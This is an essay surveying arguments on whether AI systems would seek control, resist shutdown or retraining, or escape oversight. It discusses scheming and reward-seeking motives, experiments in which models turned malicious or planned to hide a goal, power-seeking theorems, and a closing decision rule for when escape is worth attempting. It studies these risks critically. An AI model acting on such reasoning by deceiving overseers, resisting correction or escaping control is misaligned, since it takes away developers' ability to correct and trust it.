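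Some evidence suggests that models can learn to follow instructions in general. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, point to InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that developers trained to follow instructions in English. It also followed instructions in French, so it had apparently learned something broader than English habits. More advanced systems might similarly keep following instructions on tasks longer and more ambitious than any in training.

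But following instructions can mean two things, with opposite implications for shutdown. An AI that wanted to follow as many instructions as possible over its lifetime would have a reason to resist being switched off, like Omohundro's robot that wanted to keep playing chess. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith instead recommends an AI that would check each possible action against its present instructions and reject any that didn't follow them. If told to shut down, it would do so, even though it could then follow no more instructions.

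Such an AI could still work hard towards a distant result. Carlsmith compares it to a virtuous person who tries to save children's lives because being virtuous involves doing so. Copies of the same AI would receive different instructions, so they could work towards different results, and none would value its result for its own sake.

This kind of AI would have no desire to dominate people. But an instruction such as "make me as much money as possible over the next ten years" would still give it a reason to seek control, because an owner who changed the instruction in the third year would reduce the profit. Carlsmith accepts this but argues that companies can limit the problem. They have commercial reasons to want AI that plans for years, but little reason to want AI that plans for the rest of time. Many useful jobs, such as watching other AI systems for suspicious behaviour, don't need long-term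 goals.

### Refusing an action whatever its results

An owner who wants money usually also wants the AI to obey the law. Carlsmith hopes that AI systems can have motives that rule out certain actions because of what those actions are. An agent that rejects lying in this way won't lie today even if telling the truth will lead it to tell five lies later. Philosophers would say it is not consequentialist about lying, because it doesn't judge lies only by their results.

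A very persistent agent can have a motive like this. In the software project, the agent might try forty ways to make the last test pass and never consider altering the test. It would want the translation in Soares's sense, since it would overcome a great many obstacles, but it would leave some alone. Soares's argument shows that long tasks require flexibility about means, but not that this flexibility must be complete.

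Yudkowsky offers a reason to doubt that powerful AI would keep such scruples. An agent that prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples might pay a little for each swap and end up with the fruit it started with. Yudkowsky thinks powerful agents will avoid losses like this, and so will act as if they were maximising a single, consistent measure of value. Carlsmith replies that an agent can refuse to lie without having circular preferences. Even if its scruples did leave it worse off, the loss might be too small to matter. People who want to be more successful usually gain more from a public speaking class than from removing every inconsistency in their preferences.

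Carlsmith takes a more practical objection seriously. An AI that is trying hard to reach a result will tend to find options its scruples don't cover, a problem that safety researchers call the "nearest unblocked neighbor". An AI that hates lying might mislead people using only true statements, or build a second AI that has no objection to lying. Ngo and colleagues describe an AI that values both honesty and making as much money as possible. If its idea of honesty differs even slightly from people's, some of its best moneymaking plans will probably be ones that it considers honest and people don't.

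Carlsmith doesn't think the AI's idea of honesty has to match the human one exactly. Suppose an AI has a concept, "schmonesty", that agrees with honesty in training but differs from it in some strange cases. The AI would be safe as long as it still refused to deceive people in the situations that gave it a real chance to escape. Carlsmith compares this to software that recognises cats in photographs. Someone can construct images that fool the software but not a person, yet it works well enough on ordinary photographs, including unfamiliar ones.

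The comparison is helpful but probably too optimistic for an AI under pressure to get results. People don't usually photograph cats to fool the software, whereas an AI searching for profitable plans would be drawn to any case where its idea of honesty was too lax. Carlsmith therefore relies partly on limiting what the AI can do, so that few dangerous plans are open to it. Scruples such as honesty give the AI a reason not to act on an instrumental interest in control, but they don't remove that interest. Whether the reason is strong enough depends on what the AI could gain.

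### By any means available

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, doubts that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) will naturally have scruples. Byrnes asks how an AI finds the right actions when it achieves something that random actions almost never would, and sees only two answers in practice. Either the AI learned to imitate people who could already do such things, or it searched for actions that would bring about a result.

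By default, reinforcement learning and planning programs look for whatever maximises their objective "by any means available", so their programmers have to deliberately exclude unwanted methods. A program whose objective is to make somebody happy may favour drugging them, and one that is penalised for lying may try to avoid getting caught.

Byrnes doesn't think today's language models are ruthless, because they owe nearly all their abilities to imitating human text and most humans aren't ruthless. But Byrnes also thinks that imitation can't take AI far beyond what people already know. Byrnes imagines sealing millions of AI systems in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years and opening it to find whole new sciences. To do this without human help, the systems would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep, and Byrnes argues that it would have to depend on results. The influence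 of the original human text would then fade, and the systems would become ruthless.

One commenter objected that developers now train language models with more and more reinforcement learning, which makes it less certain that imitation explains their abilities. The objection has become stronger since Byrnes wrote in February. As Alexander pointed out to Pinker, an internal OpenAI model has now solved the Navier–Stokes problem. If imitation can't produce discoveries like that, language models must already be using the kind of search that Byrnes fears. If it can, Byrnes has underestimated imitation, and superintelligence might need less ruthless search than he thinks.

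People are also a difficult case for the theory. They invented science and industry from scratch by pursuing results, yet most of them care about others. Byrnes attributes this to evolved social instincts and says nobody knows how to give AI an equivalent. The commenter suggested that a model might acquire one by imitating people, then keep it while learning to make discoveries. That would be much easier than designing social instincts, but it would work only if the imitation survived later training.

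Byrnes uses "sociopath" to mean an AI with callous indifference to whether anyone lives or dies. Such an AI would not enjoy having power over others or desire to dominate them, but it would take control whenever doing so helped with its objective, and would not hesitate over the methods. Byrnes therefore predicts an instrumental interest in control without the scruples that Carlsmith hopes will restrain it.

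### Characters from human writing

Imitation may not be as safe as Byrnes suggests, because human writing includes tyrants as well as ordinary people. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a language model resembles an author who has learned to write a great many characters. Later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant that users talk to. On this view, dangerous behaviour would come from familiar traits such as ambition, megalomania, paranoia or resentment.

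The three researchers work at Anthropic, and much of their evidence comes from experiments in which training on one narrow habit changed a model's whole character. In one, a model trained to slip security flaws into code began to produce answers that expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. A person who secretly sabotages a customer's program is more likely than most to be malicious, and the model seems to have inferred that the character it was playing was malicious.

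A variation on the experiment supports this explanation. When researchers used the same flawed code but had the user ask for it, the model did not become broadly malicious. Marks and colleagues liken the difference to that between praising a child for bullying, which teaches the child to be a bully, and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act.

Stories about AI contain villains that a model can imitate. In one test, researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, an unfinished sentence about not revealing its secret goal. The model completed the sentence with "making paperclips" and planned how to keep this hidden. Its training is unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips, so it probably took the idea from writing about AI risk. The test is good evidence of where a model gets a motive, but it doesn't show that Claude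 Opus 4 had been hiding anything, because the researchers supplied the premise that it had a secret.

Imitation gives the most direct reason of any source of motives to expect a desire to dominate, because a model that can play a character who loves power might become that character. It could also become a character who resists being switched off out of fear of death but doesn't want to rule anyone, or, as developers intend, an assistant who wants neither to rule nor to avoid being switched off. The outcome depends on the characters in the training text and on what later training implies about the assistant, not on strategic skill. Marks and colleagues therefore recommend adding stories about admirable AI to the training material, and cite an experiment by Tice and colleagues in which more descriptions of well-behaved AI led to better behaviour.

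But the character may not be the only part of the model with preferences. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user was about to flip a coin. Heads meant the model would get a probability puzzle, a kind of task it prefers, and tails meant it would have to help poison a city's water. Asked to continue the user's message rather than answer it, the model wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. In similar tests, the version that had only learned to predict text usually gave the two outcomes about equal odds.

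So training had given the model preferences that affected even the words it wrote for someone other than the assistant. Marks and colleagues don't think this settles whether the model has aims of its own, separate from the assistant character's. They expect that much more reinforcement learning would give such aims more opportunities to develop, but they found their theory no less useful in 2025, when companies greatly increased this kind of training.

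### Motives that earn rewards

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) work out which motives reinforcement learning should favour. A motive gains influence if it causes behaviour that leads developers' training methods to keep it. Several very different motives meet this condition equally well, and the table shows what each would mean for people.

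| Motive | What the AI wants for its own sake | Interest in controlling people |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | High scores in training | Instrumental, if control would raise its scores |
| Influence-seeking | For this motive to go on shaping the AI's behaviour after release | Instrumental, if developers might remove the motive |
| Scheming | Something that release makes possible, such as more paperclips years later | Instrumental, and likely for almost any long-term goal |
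| A patchwork of narrow motives | For example, passing tests when coding and pleasing users in conversation | Depends on the motives, and may be absent |

Influence-seeking means seeking influence over what the AI itself does, not over people, so it differs from a desire to dominate. Developers could distinguish it from reward-seeking by openly offering a high score for harmful behaviour. A reward-seeker would behave harmfully to get the score, even knowing that the developers would then try to train it to stop, while an influence-seeker would behave well to avoid being changed.

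*Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, from the safety research group Redwood Research, groups the first two motives together as "fitness-seeking". Redwood thinks the misalignment of current models is still somewhat incoherent but increasingly resembles fitness-seeking. It considers a fitness-seeker safer in many ways than a schemer. One reason, according to Mallen and Shlegeris, is that an AI which wants good scores may keep responding to whatever its developers reward.

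Obedience isn't on the list because it may not earn the highest score. If an agent can sometimes get more reward by ignoring its instructions, as on Thursday of the software project, training will favour motives that lead it to do so. But training doesn't always find the highest-scoring behaviour. Many models probably never try certain ways of cheating during training, so they are never rewarded for them, and their behaviour stays closer to what they learned from human text. Mallen and Shlegeris therefore treat a motive's success in training as only one influence on what an AI ends up wanting.

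Reinforcement learning could also create something close to a desire to dominate by turning a means into an end. Ngo and colleagues describe an experiment in which an agent earned rewards for opening boxes and needed a key for each one. In training there were more boxes than keys, so another key was always useful. When the researchers then gave the agent more keys than boxes, it kept collecting surplus keys, because it had learned to pursue keys skilfully whether or not they opened anything.

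An AI that often earned rewards by gaining influence over people might come to seek influence in the same way. The experiment used a very simple world, so it shows only that this kind of mistake is possible. Training on a wider range of tasks would prevent many such mistakes, since an agent that sometimes had too many keys would learn when to stop collecting them. But Ngo and colleagues point out that a great many real tasks require resources, and a great many also require other people's cooperation. Wider training might therefore do little to stop an AI from valuing either for its own sake.

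## Escape as a means to other goals

Even if training leaves an AI with no desire to dominate anyone, it may still have a reason to resist being switched off, as Omohundro's chess robot did. The coffee robot that Russell described to LeCun in 2019 is a simpler example, and its arithmetic is easy to check.

### A robot that wants only to fetch coffee

In the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Russell describes a robot that is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person might switch it off along the way, and the robot can prevent this without losing any reward. If delivering the coffee is worth 1 and the chance that the person uses the switch is 0.01, the robot earns 0.99 on average by leaving the switch alone and 1 by disabling it. These numbers are illustrative, since Russell said only that the chance could be as small as anyone liked. A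 robot that chooses the option with the higher average reward disables the switch.

More generally, if the person uses the switch with probability p, leaving the switch alone is worth 1 − p to the robot and disabling it is worth 1, so disabling it is better whenever p is above zero. The calculation has no term for fear, ambition or an opinion about the person, and it would apply equally to a door that sometimes jams.

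Zador objected that people would fight back. Russell replied, in effect, that this would make it a different problem with a different answer. He is right, but his reply doesn't settle how often a real AI would face a problem like the coffee robot's.

LeCun pointed out that the robot's interest in staying on disappears once the coffee arrives. That is true if delivering the coffee completes the goal, but some goals are hard to complete. Bostrom imagines an AI that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could count them again, check that each one met the specification, and keep repeating these checks, because every check makes success slightly more certain. It would stop only if checking had some downside or it had something better to do.

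LeCun also argued that instrumental goals drive behaviour much more weakly than built-in ones. The coffee robot's reason for touching the switch is indeed weak, since it stands to lose only a hundredth of a cup of coffee on average. It acts on that reason because its goal gives it no reason not to. If the robot also valued leaving the switch alone, at two hundredths of a cup, it would not touch it.

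### Bostrom's list of useful means

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis generalizes this reasoning beyond the coffee example. He argues that certain means improve an agent's chance of success for "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists five such means and gives exceptions to most of them.

| Means | Why it helps | When it might not |
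|---|---|---|
| Survival | The agent can go on working towards its goal | The goal does not extend into the future |
| Keeping its final goals | Its future self will still pursue them | A change of goals would win other agents' trust |
| Better reasoning | It makes better decisions | It can rely on expert advice |
| Better technology | It gets more from the same materials | Development costs more than it is worth |
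| More resources | It can build, compute and defend more | Rivals already hold what is within reach |

The first two conflict most directly with human control. An agent that wants to survive has a reason to resist shutdown, and one that wants to keep its goals has a reason to resist retraining. Bostrom thinks keeping its goals would matter more to software than survival, because software can copy itself. An AI with a thousand copies might lose little when somebody shuts one down, but could lose everything it was working for if its developers retrained them all.

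*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. This argument has some merit, since an agent that has given up making paperclips is not failing at anything it still wants. But an agent deciding whether to accept retraining would judge it by its current goal, as Gandhi would judge a pill that would make him want to kill. It would therefore tend to resist, whether or not rationality requires it to.

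Bostrom adds that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise its instrumental reasons. Greater skill would make an AI better at noticing that people's control stands in the way of the goal it already has. This links skill to seeking control, but it differs from the link Pinker rejected because the AI would not gain a new final goal.

The same reasoning can lead an AI to cooperate, though only while people remain useful to it. Bostrom warns that an AI calculating the digits of pi would turn against people as soon as it expected that getting rid of them would let it calculate more digits.

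### Why more goals might favour staying on

Examples like these show that some goals give an AI a reason to resist shutdown, but the thesis is about most goals. A small case shows how to argue for this without knowing what the AI wants. Suppose that shutdown leads to outcome A, while an AI that stays on can choose between B and C. Suppose also that all six ways of ranking the three outcomes are equally likely. The AI accepts shutdown under the two rankings that put A first and prefers to stay on under the other four, which make up two-thirds of the cases.

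This AI stays on because more of the outcomes it might like best are available that way, not because it values being on. If staying on gave it k outcomes to choose from, it would prefer to stay on with probability k/(k + 1), which is 99 per cent when k is 99.

That figure depends heavily on what counts as a separate outcome. If B and C were the same factory painted in different colours, an AI that didn't care about colour would have only one real alternative to A, and the probability would drop to a half.

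*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned this kind of counting into a theorem. It uses a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between a fixed set of states by choosing actions. A reward function, R, assigns each state a number for how good it is for the agent to be there. A discount rate, γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards, so that a reward t steps away counts for γ^t of its full value. An optimal agent chooses the actions that give it the largest total discounted reward.

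They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. The power of a state s is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V*(s, γ) is the largest total reward the agent can earn starting from s, and E means the average over many possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't affect that reward. The fraction at the front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can stay, or move to one other state and remain there, has a power of 2/3, because the larger of two such numbers averages 2/3.

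The main theorem concerns an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future. Let D be a set of situations in which the agent could end up, such as everything it could settle into while running, and let D′ be another set, such as remaining off for ever. D contains a copy of D′ if swapping some states with one another would turn D′ into part of D. As long as neither set shares states with the agent's other long-run possibilities,

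P(D) ≥most P(D′),

where P(D) is the probability that ending up in D is optimal. The sign "≥most" works like a vote. Take any reward function and hand out its rewards to the states in every possible way. Each version then votes for whichever set contains its best result, and D always gets at least as many votes as D′. If the rewards are 5, 3 and 1, for example, and there are two states the agent could settle into while running, being off gets the 5 in only two of the six versions.

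Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. In one position, a ghost kills the player immediately if they go left, while other directions lead to thousands of possible long-run situations. If the rules of movement stay the same but the scoring changes, most scoring rules favour not going left, even though most of these rules look nothing like the game's real one.

The result is not true by definition, because the action that leads to more power is sometimes less likely to be optimal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) gives a case in which one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to a power of 2/3, yet the first is optimal with a probability of only 1/3. Power is an average over goals, so an action can lead to high power by being far better for a few goals while being slightly worse for most. The main theorem covers where optimal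 agents end up, but doesn't cover every step they take to get there.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the theorem. It covers optimal agents in finite, fully observable worlds, though the researchers expect the main conclusions to hold more widely. It counts every reshuffled reward function equally, whereas developers try to choose a good one. It also does not show that an agent would take power away from people. The researchers conjecture that agents that care about the distant future will tend to gather resources at others' expense, but say they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers others.

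### When one position gives more power than another

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) makes weaker assumptions about what the agent wants. The agent faces a decision tree, in which choices and chance events lead to a final outcome. Each plan gives the agent a lottery, meaning a probability for each outcome. The agent may rank the outcomes in any way, and it picks the plan with the best expected result.

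Tarsney represents complete ignorance about an agent's goals by drawing them at random under three conditions: no outcome is more likely than another to be the agent's favourite, no set of preferences is ruled out in advance, and the agent almost certainly cares about something. Power is weakly convergent if such an agent is at least as likely to choose a more powerful position as a less powerful one. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the more powerful one, and absolutely convergent if the agent is certain to do so.

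Which of these holds depends on what "more powerful" means.

| The more powerful position offers | Convergence |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the other offers, and at least one more | Strict |
| Every lottery the other offers, with room to improve on each in every direction | Absolute |
| The same as the first row, but only after swapping some outcomes | Weak |
| The same as the second row, but only after swapping some outcomes | Strict |

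The argument for the first row is that an extra option can't make an agent's best option worse, because the agent can ignore it. For some goals the extra option is the best one available, so an agent with such a goal prefers the more powerful position, which offers it. For all other goals the two positions are equally good and the agent picks at random. So over all possible goals, the agent picks the more powerful position more than half the time.

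Survival roughly fits this description. An AI that stays on could usually achieve much the same effect as being off by doing nothing, and it could also do other things. Extra information fits too, since an agent can ignore what it learns. All-purpose resources such as money or computing power come closer to the second row, because they could help with almost any goal.

Extra options can be useless when the comparison involves swapping outcomes. Suppose one path gives a 1/2 chance of winning a car, a 1/3 chance of a boat and a 1/6 chance of a bicycle. The other path lets the agent choose between two lotteries, both of which make the boat likelier than the car and leave the bicycle at 1/6. The second path has more options, but an agent that prefers cars to boats takes the first path, and one that prefers boats takes the second. If the agent's goals are random, it is equally likely to take either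 path.

Real choices usually close off some possibilities while opening others. Tarsney proves that no ranking by power can cover all such choices and still predict what random agents will choose. The proof compares two kinds of influence. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the other, it can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest. The table gives the expected value of each position to two agents, who value a good outcome at 1 and a bad one at 0.

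| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Boost one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes are good | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is good | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The first agent wants protection against the one thing it dislikes, and the second wants a better chance of the one thing it likes. Neither position gives more power in a sense useful to both, so we can't predict which one an agent will choose without knowing something about its goals.

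Escape often involves this kind of trade-off. An AI that copied itself to an outside server would no longer need its developer's permission to keep running, but it would lose the developer's computers, its access to customers and any chance of people's trust. Whether this would serve the AI well or very badly depends on its goals, and the theorems don't show which case is more common among real AI systems.

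Instrumental convergence arguments predict more when an agent has a good chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for any goal, because the agent can get whatever outcome it likes best. Absolute power is probably impossible, but Tarsney shows that coming close to it would be almost as attractive. Most agents with a good chance of coming close would be tempted to seek power, unless doing so had serious downsides or they could already expect to do very well without it. In a world with many strong rivals, where nobody can get near absolute power, instrumental convergence might tell us little about what an AI would do.

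An agent can gain power in this sense without taking any from people. Tarsney imagines a group ordering a pizza in which everyone would agree to any topping that one of them suggested. Each person then has absolute power over the pizza at the same time. People compete for power only when they want different things and won't give way. An AI whose goals people would gladly support might gain a great deal of power with their help, but a misaligned AI would be more likely to want something that they would try to stop.

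### Useful, likely and catastrophic

A theorem about what would serve most goals is still some way from a prediction about behaviour. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, says that people who argue from one to the other often run together three claims:

- Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents would probably pursue power.
- They would probably pursue so much that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

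Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank, even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because Thorstad also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people pursue some money, far fewer would commit a robbery to get it, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control of the world. Each more extreme behaviour therefore needs its own argument.

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, makes a similar point about the first step. Being a billionaire would probably help Gallow's goals, but trying to become one would take a lot of time and probably fail. Likewise, an AI might benefit from more computers but not find it worthwhile to get them. Some people reply that a superintelligence could acquire almost anything with few drawbacks. Gallow answers that a drawback is whatever an agent doesn't want, so nobody can say what the drawbacks would be for an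 AI without knowing what it wants.

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that even the first claim relies on an account of what it means to promote a goal, and doubts that the leading accounts support the dangerous version of the thesis.

For the coffee robot, the second claim follows from the first because the robot has only one goal and loses nothing by disabling the switch. The second claim might not follow for an AI with several goals. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that even if survival is useful for one of an agent's goals, it may harm others, such as respecting what people want. Whether the agent would try to survive then depends on how it balances those goals.

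The third claim is even harder to establish. A slightly misaligned AI might value people drinking green tea a little more than its developers intended. Retraining would weaken that value, so the AI would have some reason to avoid being retrained. But it would also care about nearly everything else its developers care about, and a catastrophe would be very bad for people, including those who drink tea.

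Thorstad thinks that language models are much less likely than Russell's robot to pursue one goal at the expense of everything else. Asked to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, GPT-4o refused to give everybody tumours for research and gave sensible moral reasons. This is mild evidence that training gives such models goals besides the one in their instructions, though answering a question well is much easier than acting well under pressure.

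### What random desires would favour

Gallow also tests the thesis on its own terms, by assuming that a superintelligence gets its desires at random and asking what it would probably choose. If it has only one choice to make, between two actions, it is as likely to prefer one as the other, even if one looks more useful to a human observer.

Three biases do appear. One is that, when there are more than two actions to choose from, the agent is somewhat more likely to pick one with a predictable result. An action that could lead to many different futures is seldom the best, because it mixes good futures with bad. This bias gives little support to Bostrom's list. For example, improving its own mind might make an AI's future less predictable, which would count against doing so.

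The agent also tends to preserve its desires. Suppose it can either keep them and then choose between two prizes, or accept new desires that will make it choose the first prize. Two of the three possible endings require it to keep its desires, so if each ending is equally likely to be its favourite, it keeps them two times in three. Gallow considers this the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. The tendency matters for human control because retraining is meant to change what an AI pursues.

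Finally, the agent favours actions that allow more choices later. This supports the small example with outcomes A, B and C, but an action that allows more choices can also be dangerous. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option and end the game, or play a round of Russian roulette with a one in six chance of death. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. An agent with random desires will probably play the first round, because stopping after two, three or four rounds would each be a different ending, and it might like any of these best.

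This shows that a bias towards more choices doesn't have to protect an agent's life. It also makes random desires look like a poor model of a real AI. A system trained to run a warehouse would care about the warehouse, not about the number of rounds it had survived. Gallow doubts that an AI's desires would be random, and makes that assumption only because arguments like Bostrom's seem to make it.

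Gallow concludes that the thesis contains some truth but is "mostly false", and that the biases do not make catastrophe the default result. A bias can make an action more likely but still leave it unlikely. For example, people asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500 million than 456,034, but they probably won't say either.

Gallow and Tarsney reach different conclusions partly because they describe outcomes differently. In his case for survival, Tarsney assumes that an AI sitting idle has roughly the same result as an AI that is off, so staying on offers everything that shutdown does and more. Gallow lets the agent care about every detail of the world, including which choice it made. An agent might then value being off in itself, and idling would not give it that. Gallow's approach is more general, but Tarsney's seems closer to the AI systems people worry about,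 whose goals would mostly concern software, money or factories.

### Dreamland and the problem with counting

Thorstad has a more direct objection to the theorem of Turner and colleagues. In their model, shutdown is usually a single state that the agent can never leave, which is why it is optimal under so few reward functions. Suppose developers replace it with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states in which the agent does things like counting sheep. The agent can move freely among these states but can never leave Dreamland.

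If Dreamland is large enough to contain a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If this prediction is sound, developers have an easy solution to the shutdown problem. A defender of the theorem could reply that a clever agent would see little difference between counting one sheep and counting another, and so would care no more about Dreamland than about being off. But the defender would then have to give up the assumption that more states mean more reasons to go somewhere, which was the basis for predicting that agents would avoid shutdown.

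This is a good objection to treating the count as a probability, and it raises the problem of the two factory colours on a larger scale. It is less of a problem for Tarsney's first kind of power, which doesn't depend on the number of states. An agent outside Dreamland could presumably count sheep too, so it has Dreamland's options as well as its own. If it doesn't care where it counts them, it gains nothing by entering Dreamland.

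Thorstad also questions whether reshuffled goals are relevant to a particular agent. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers would produce a robber, but that doesn't mean Thorstad came close to being one. Adding blackmail and murder to the options would mean that most ways of reshuffling the values favour a crime, but it wouldn't make Thorstad any more likely to commit one.

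Krakovna and Kramár tried to include training in the theory. Thorstad explains that their theorem assumes an agent learns some reward function that works perfectly in every situation it met in training, with all such functions equally likely. Training then doesn't constrain the rewards in situations the agent never met. In a new situation where the agent could shut down or go on to many other states, going on is the better choice under most of the functions that fit its training, as long as the agent cares enough about the distant future.

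Thorstad replies that language models apply what they have learned to new cases, so the functions that fit their training are not all equally likely. Similarly, a person who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes won't steal an unattended albino snake, even if they have never seen one. That seems right, but the agent that kept collecting keys it had no use for also applied what it had learned, and it had learned the wrong thing. To predict whether an AI will accept shutdown in a new situation, researchers need to know what it learned from earlier ones.

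### Asking an agent to stop

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has a theorem that puts the coffee robot's reasoning in a much more general form and doesn't rely on counting goals. As Thorstad describes it, an agent can press its own shutdown button, leave it alone or try to prevent anyone from pressing it. Thornley makes six assumptions, including that the agent cares only about the results of interfering with the button, not about the interference itself. Under these assumptions, the agent will reliably try to stop anyone from pressing the button if it expects to do better with the button unpressed, and will press it itself if it expects to do worse.

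Thorstad replies with a story about a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk. The dog would rather eat it, but drops it when told to. An AI might similarly prefer to keep working unless somebody asks it to stop. It could change its mind because it takes the request as a sign that continuing would do harm, or because it cares about doing what people ask.

Both explanations assume that the AI gives some weight to people. The coffee robot could understand the warning and still disable the switch, because its goal does not include avoiding harm to people. Thorstad accepts that an AI indifferent to people would be a problem, but says that anyone predicting a catastrophe has to argue that AI would be indifferent. An AI can fail to do everything people want and still be far from indifferent to them, just as Thorstad's dog sometimes disobeys but would never eat its owner.

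Developers might also remove an AI's reason to resist shutdown. Cullen and colleagues, whose work Thorstad discusses, trained small agents to collect coins in a grid world without preferring longer or shorter runs. An agent could extend its run by stepping on a button. The trained agents chose between short and long runs more or less at random, then collected coins well in the time they had. Unlike the coffee robot, such an agent gains nothing by extending its run.

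This has a drawback. In one example, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. Thorstad points out that an agent with no preference about how long a run lasts will often miss the coins it could have collected in the extra steps, however many there are. The experiment shows that an agent can be competent without having a reason to stay switched on. But it used very simple worlds, so it isn't evidence that the method would work for a language model that manages projects.

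### How much the argument needs to prove

Gallow remarked that if power means being able to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, then calling it useful is trivial, because free birthday candles are useful in the same way. Tarsney replies that the results also imply that an agent will risk a bad outcome to get a position that is better in every direction, if the risk is small enough. Nobody would expect an agent to take such a risk for birthday candles.

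The bank robbery example raises the different difficulty that an AI might dislike seeking power in itself. Tarsney agrees that nobody could then be certain it would take any opportunity to gain power. But if people know nothing about its goals, it is as likely to be attracted to power as averse to it. The two possibilities would roughly cancel out, so the AI would still be somewhat more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. This answer depends on complete ignorance of the AI's goals, but developers who train an AI to respect people's decisions have some reason to expect it to be averse to power.

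Tarsney notes that power-seeking doesn't have to be nearly certain to be worrying, since an even chance of it in the first superintelligent AI would be more than enough. Tarsney doesn't claim that the chance is that high, and is unsure how much weight the whole argument deserves, because the tendency may turn out to be fairly easy to train away.

Carlsmith's version of the argument avoids some of these objections because it doesn't start from random goals. As Thorstad sets it out, Carlsmith argues that by 2070 people will be able to build powerful AI agents and will have strong incentives to do so, but that aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use. He expects some of the misaligned agents to seek power over people in high-impact ways, and argues that their power-seeking will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power, which will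 be a catastrophe.

Thorstad shows that nobody has established that a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue power to the point of catastrophe, but Carlsmith's premise about seeking power concerns only some misaligned agents. If companies release thousands of different AI systems, a few with the wrong goals and a good opportunity could be enough to cause a catastrophe. The argument still needs evidence that such systems will exist, and Thorstad is right that a theorem about reshuffled goals can't provide it.

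Carlsmith also begins with an AI that is already misbehaving. In a passage that Tarsney quotes, Carlsmith says that power is useful for achieving objectives "almost by definition", and that an agent pursuing a problematic objective in ways nobody intended will generally have an incentive to gain power, other things being equal. The bank robbery is a weaker objection to this claim, because the scruples that stop Thorstad from robbing a bank may have gone wrong in such an AI. But other things may not be equal, and an AI whose objective is wrong in one respect could still have most of its scruples.

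Whether a misaligned AI would have reason to escape human control is a more modest question than whether it would disempower humanity. Copying its parameters to another server or disabling a log for an afternoon would count as escape. An AI could do either without being indifferent to everyone's survival, just as many people who would never rob a bank have hidden a mistake from their boss.

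## When escape would be worth attempting

A misaligned AI can have some reason to escape human control but a stronger reason to stay. To predict whether it would try to escape, people need to weigh everything it could gain against everything it could lose.

### Carlsmith's three sets of conditions

Carlsmith lists the conditions for an AI to seek power in ways its developers did not intend. First, it must be agentic enough to compare plans, act on the one it picks and stick to it long enough to carry it out. It must also think of escaping. Some AIs might never consider it because they would hate the idea, just as most employees never think about embezzling. Others might overlook an option they would have liked. Carlsmith finds relying on such oversights more worrying, because safety would then depend on a very intelligent AI continuing to make mistakes.

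The next conditions concern motivation. The AI must care about the results of its actions, and it must care about them over a long enough period to gain power and use it. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit from hacking into more computers but wouldn't have time.

In 2019 LeCun could reasonably say that almost no AI met these conditions. He pointed out in the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* that developers trained systems in advance, and that the systems then did their tasks without regard to the objective. Carlsmith thinks today's agents already meet many of the conditions, at least weakly, because companies want AI that can plan and finish a week-long project.

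Finally, the incentives must favour escape overall, by the AI's own standards. Carlsmith finds this much less certain, and admits he neglected it in an earlier report on power-seeking AI. The balance depends on how much the AI values the power it could gain, how much it minds what it would have to do, how bad failure would be, and how satisfied it is with staying under human control.

### A rule for deciding

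A simple rule combines these considerations. An AI attempts escape if

sW + (1 − s)F − K > C.

- **s** is the chance of success, as the AI estimates it.
- **W** is the value to the AI of succeeding.
- **F** is the value to the AI of trying and failing.
- **K** is its aversion to overriding people.
- **C** is the value to the AI of staying under control.

These values measure how well an outcome serves the AI's goals, whatever they are. K is subtracted whether or not the attempt succeeds, because the AI has to deceive or disobey people before it knows the outcome. If success is better than failure, then under the rule the AI tries to escape when s is greater than (C + K − F)/(W − F). The table gives invented examples in which success has a value of 1.

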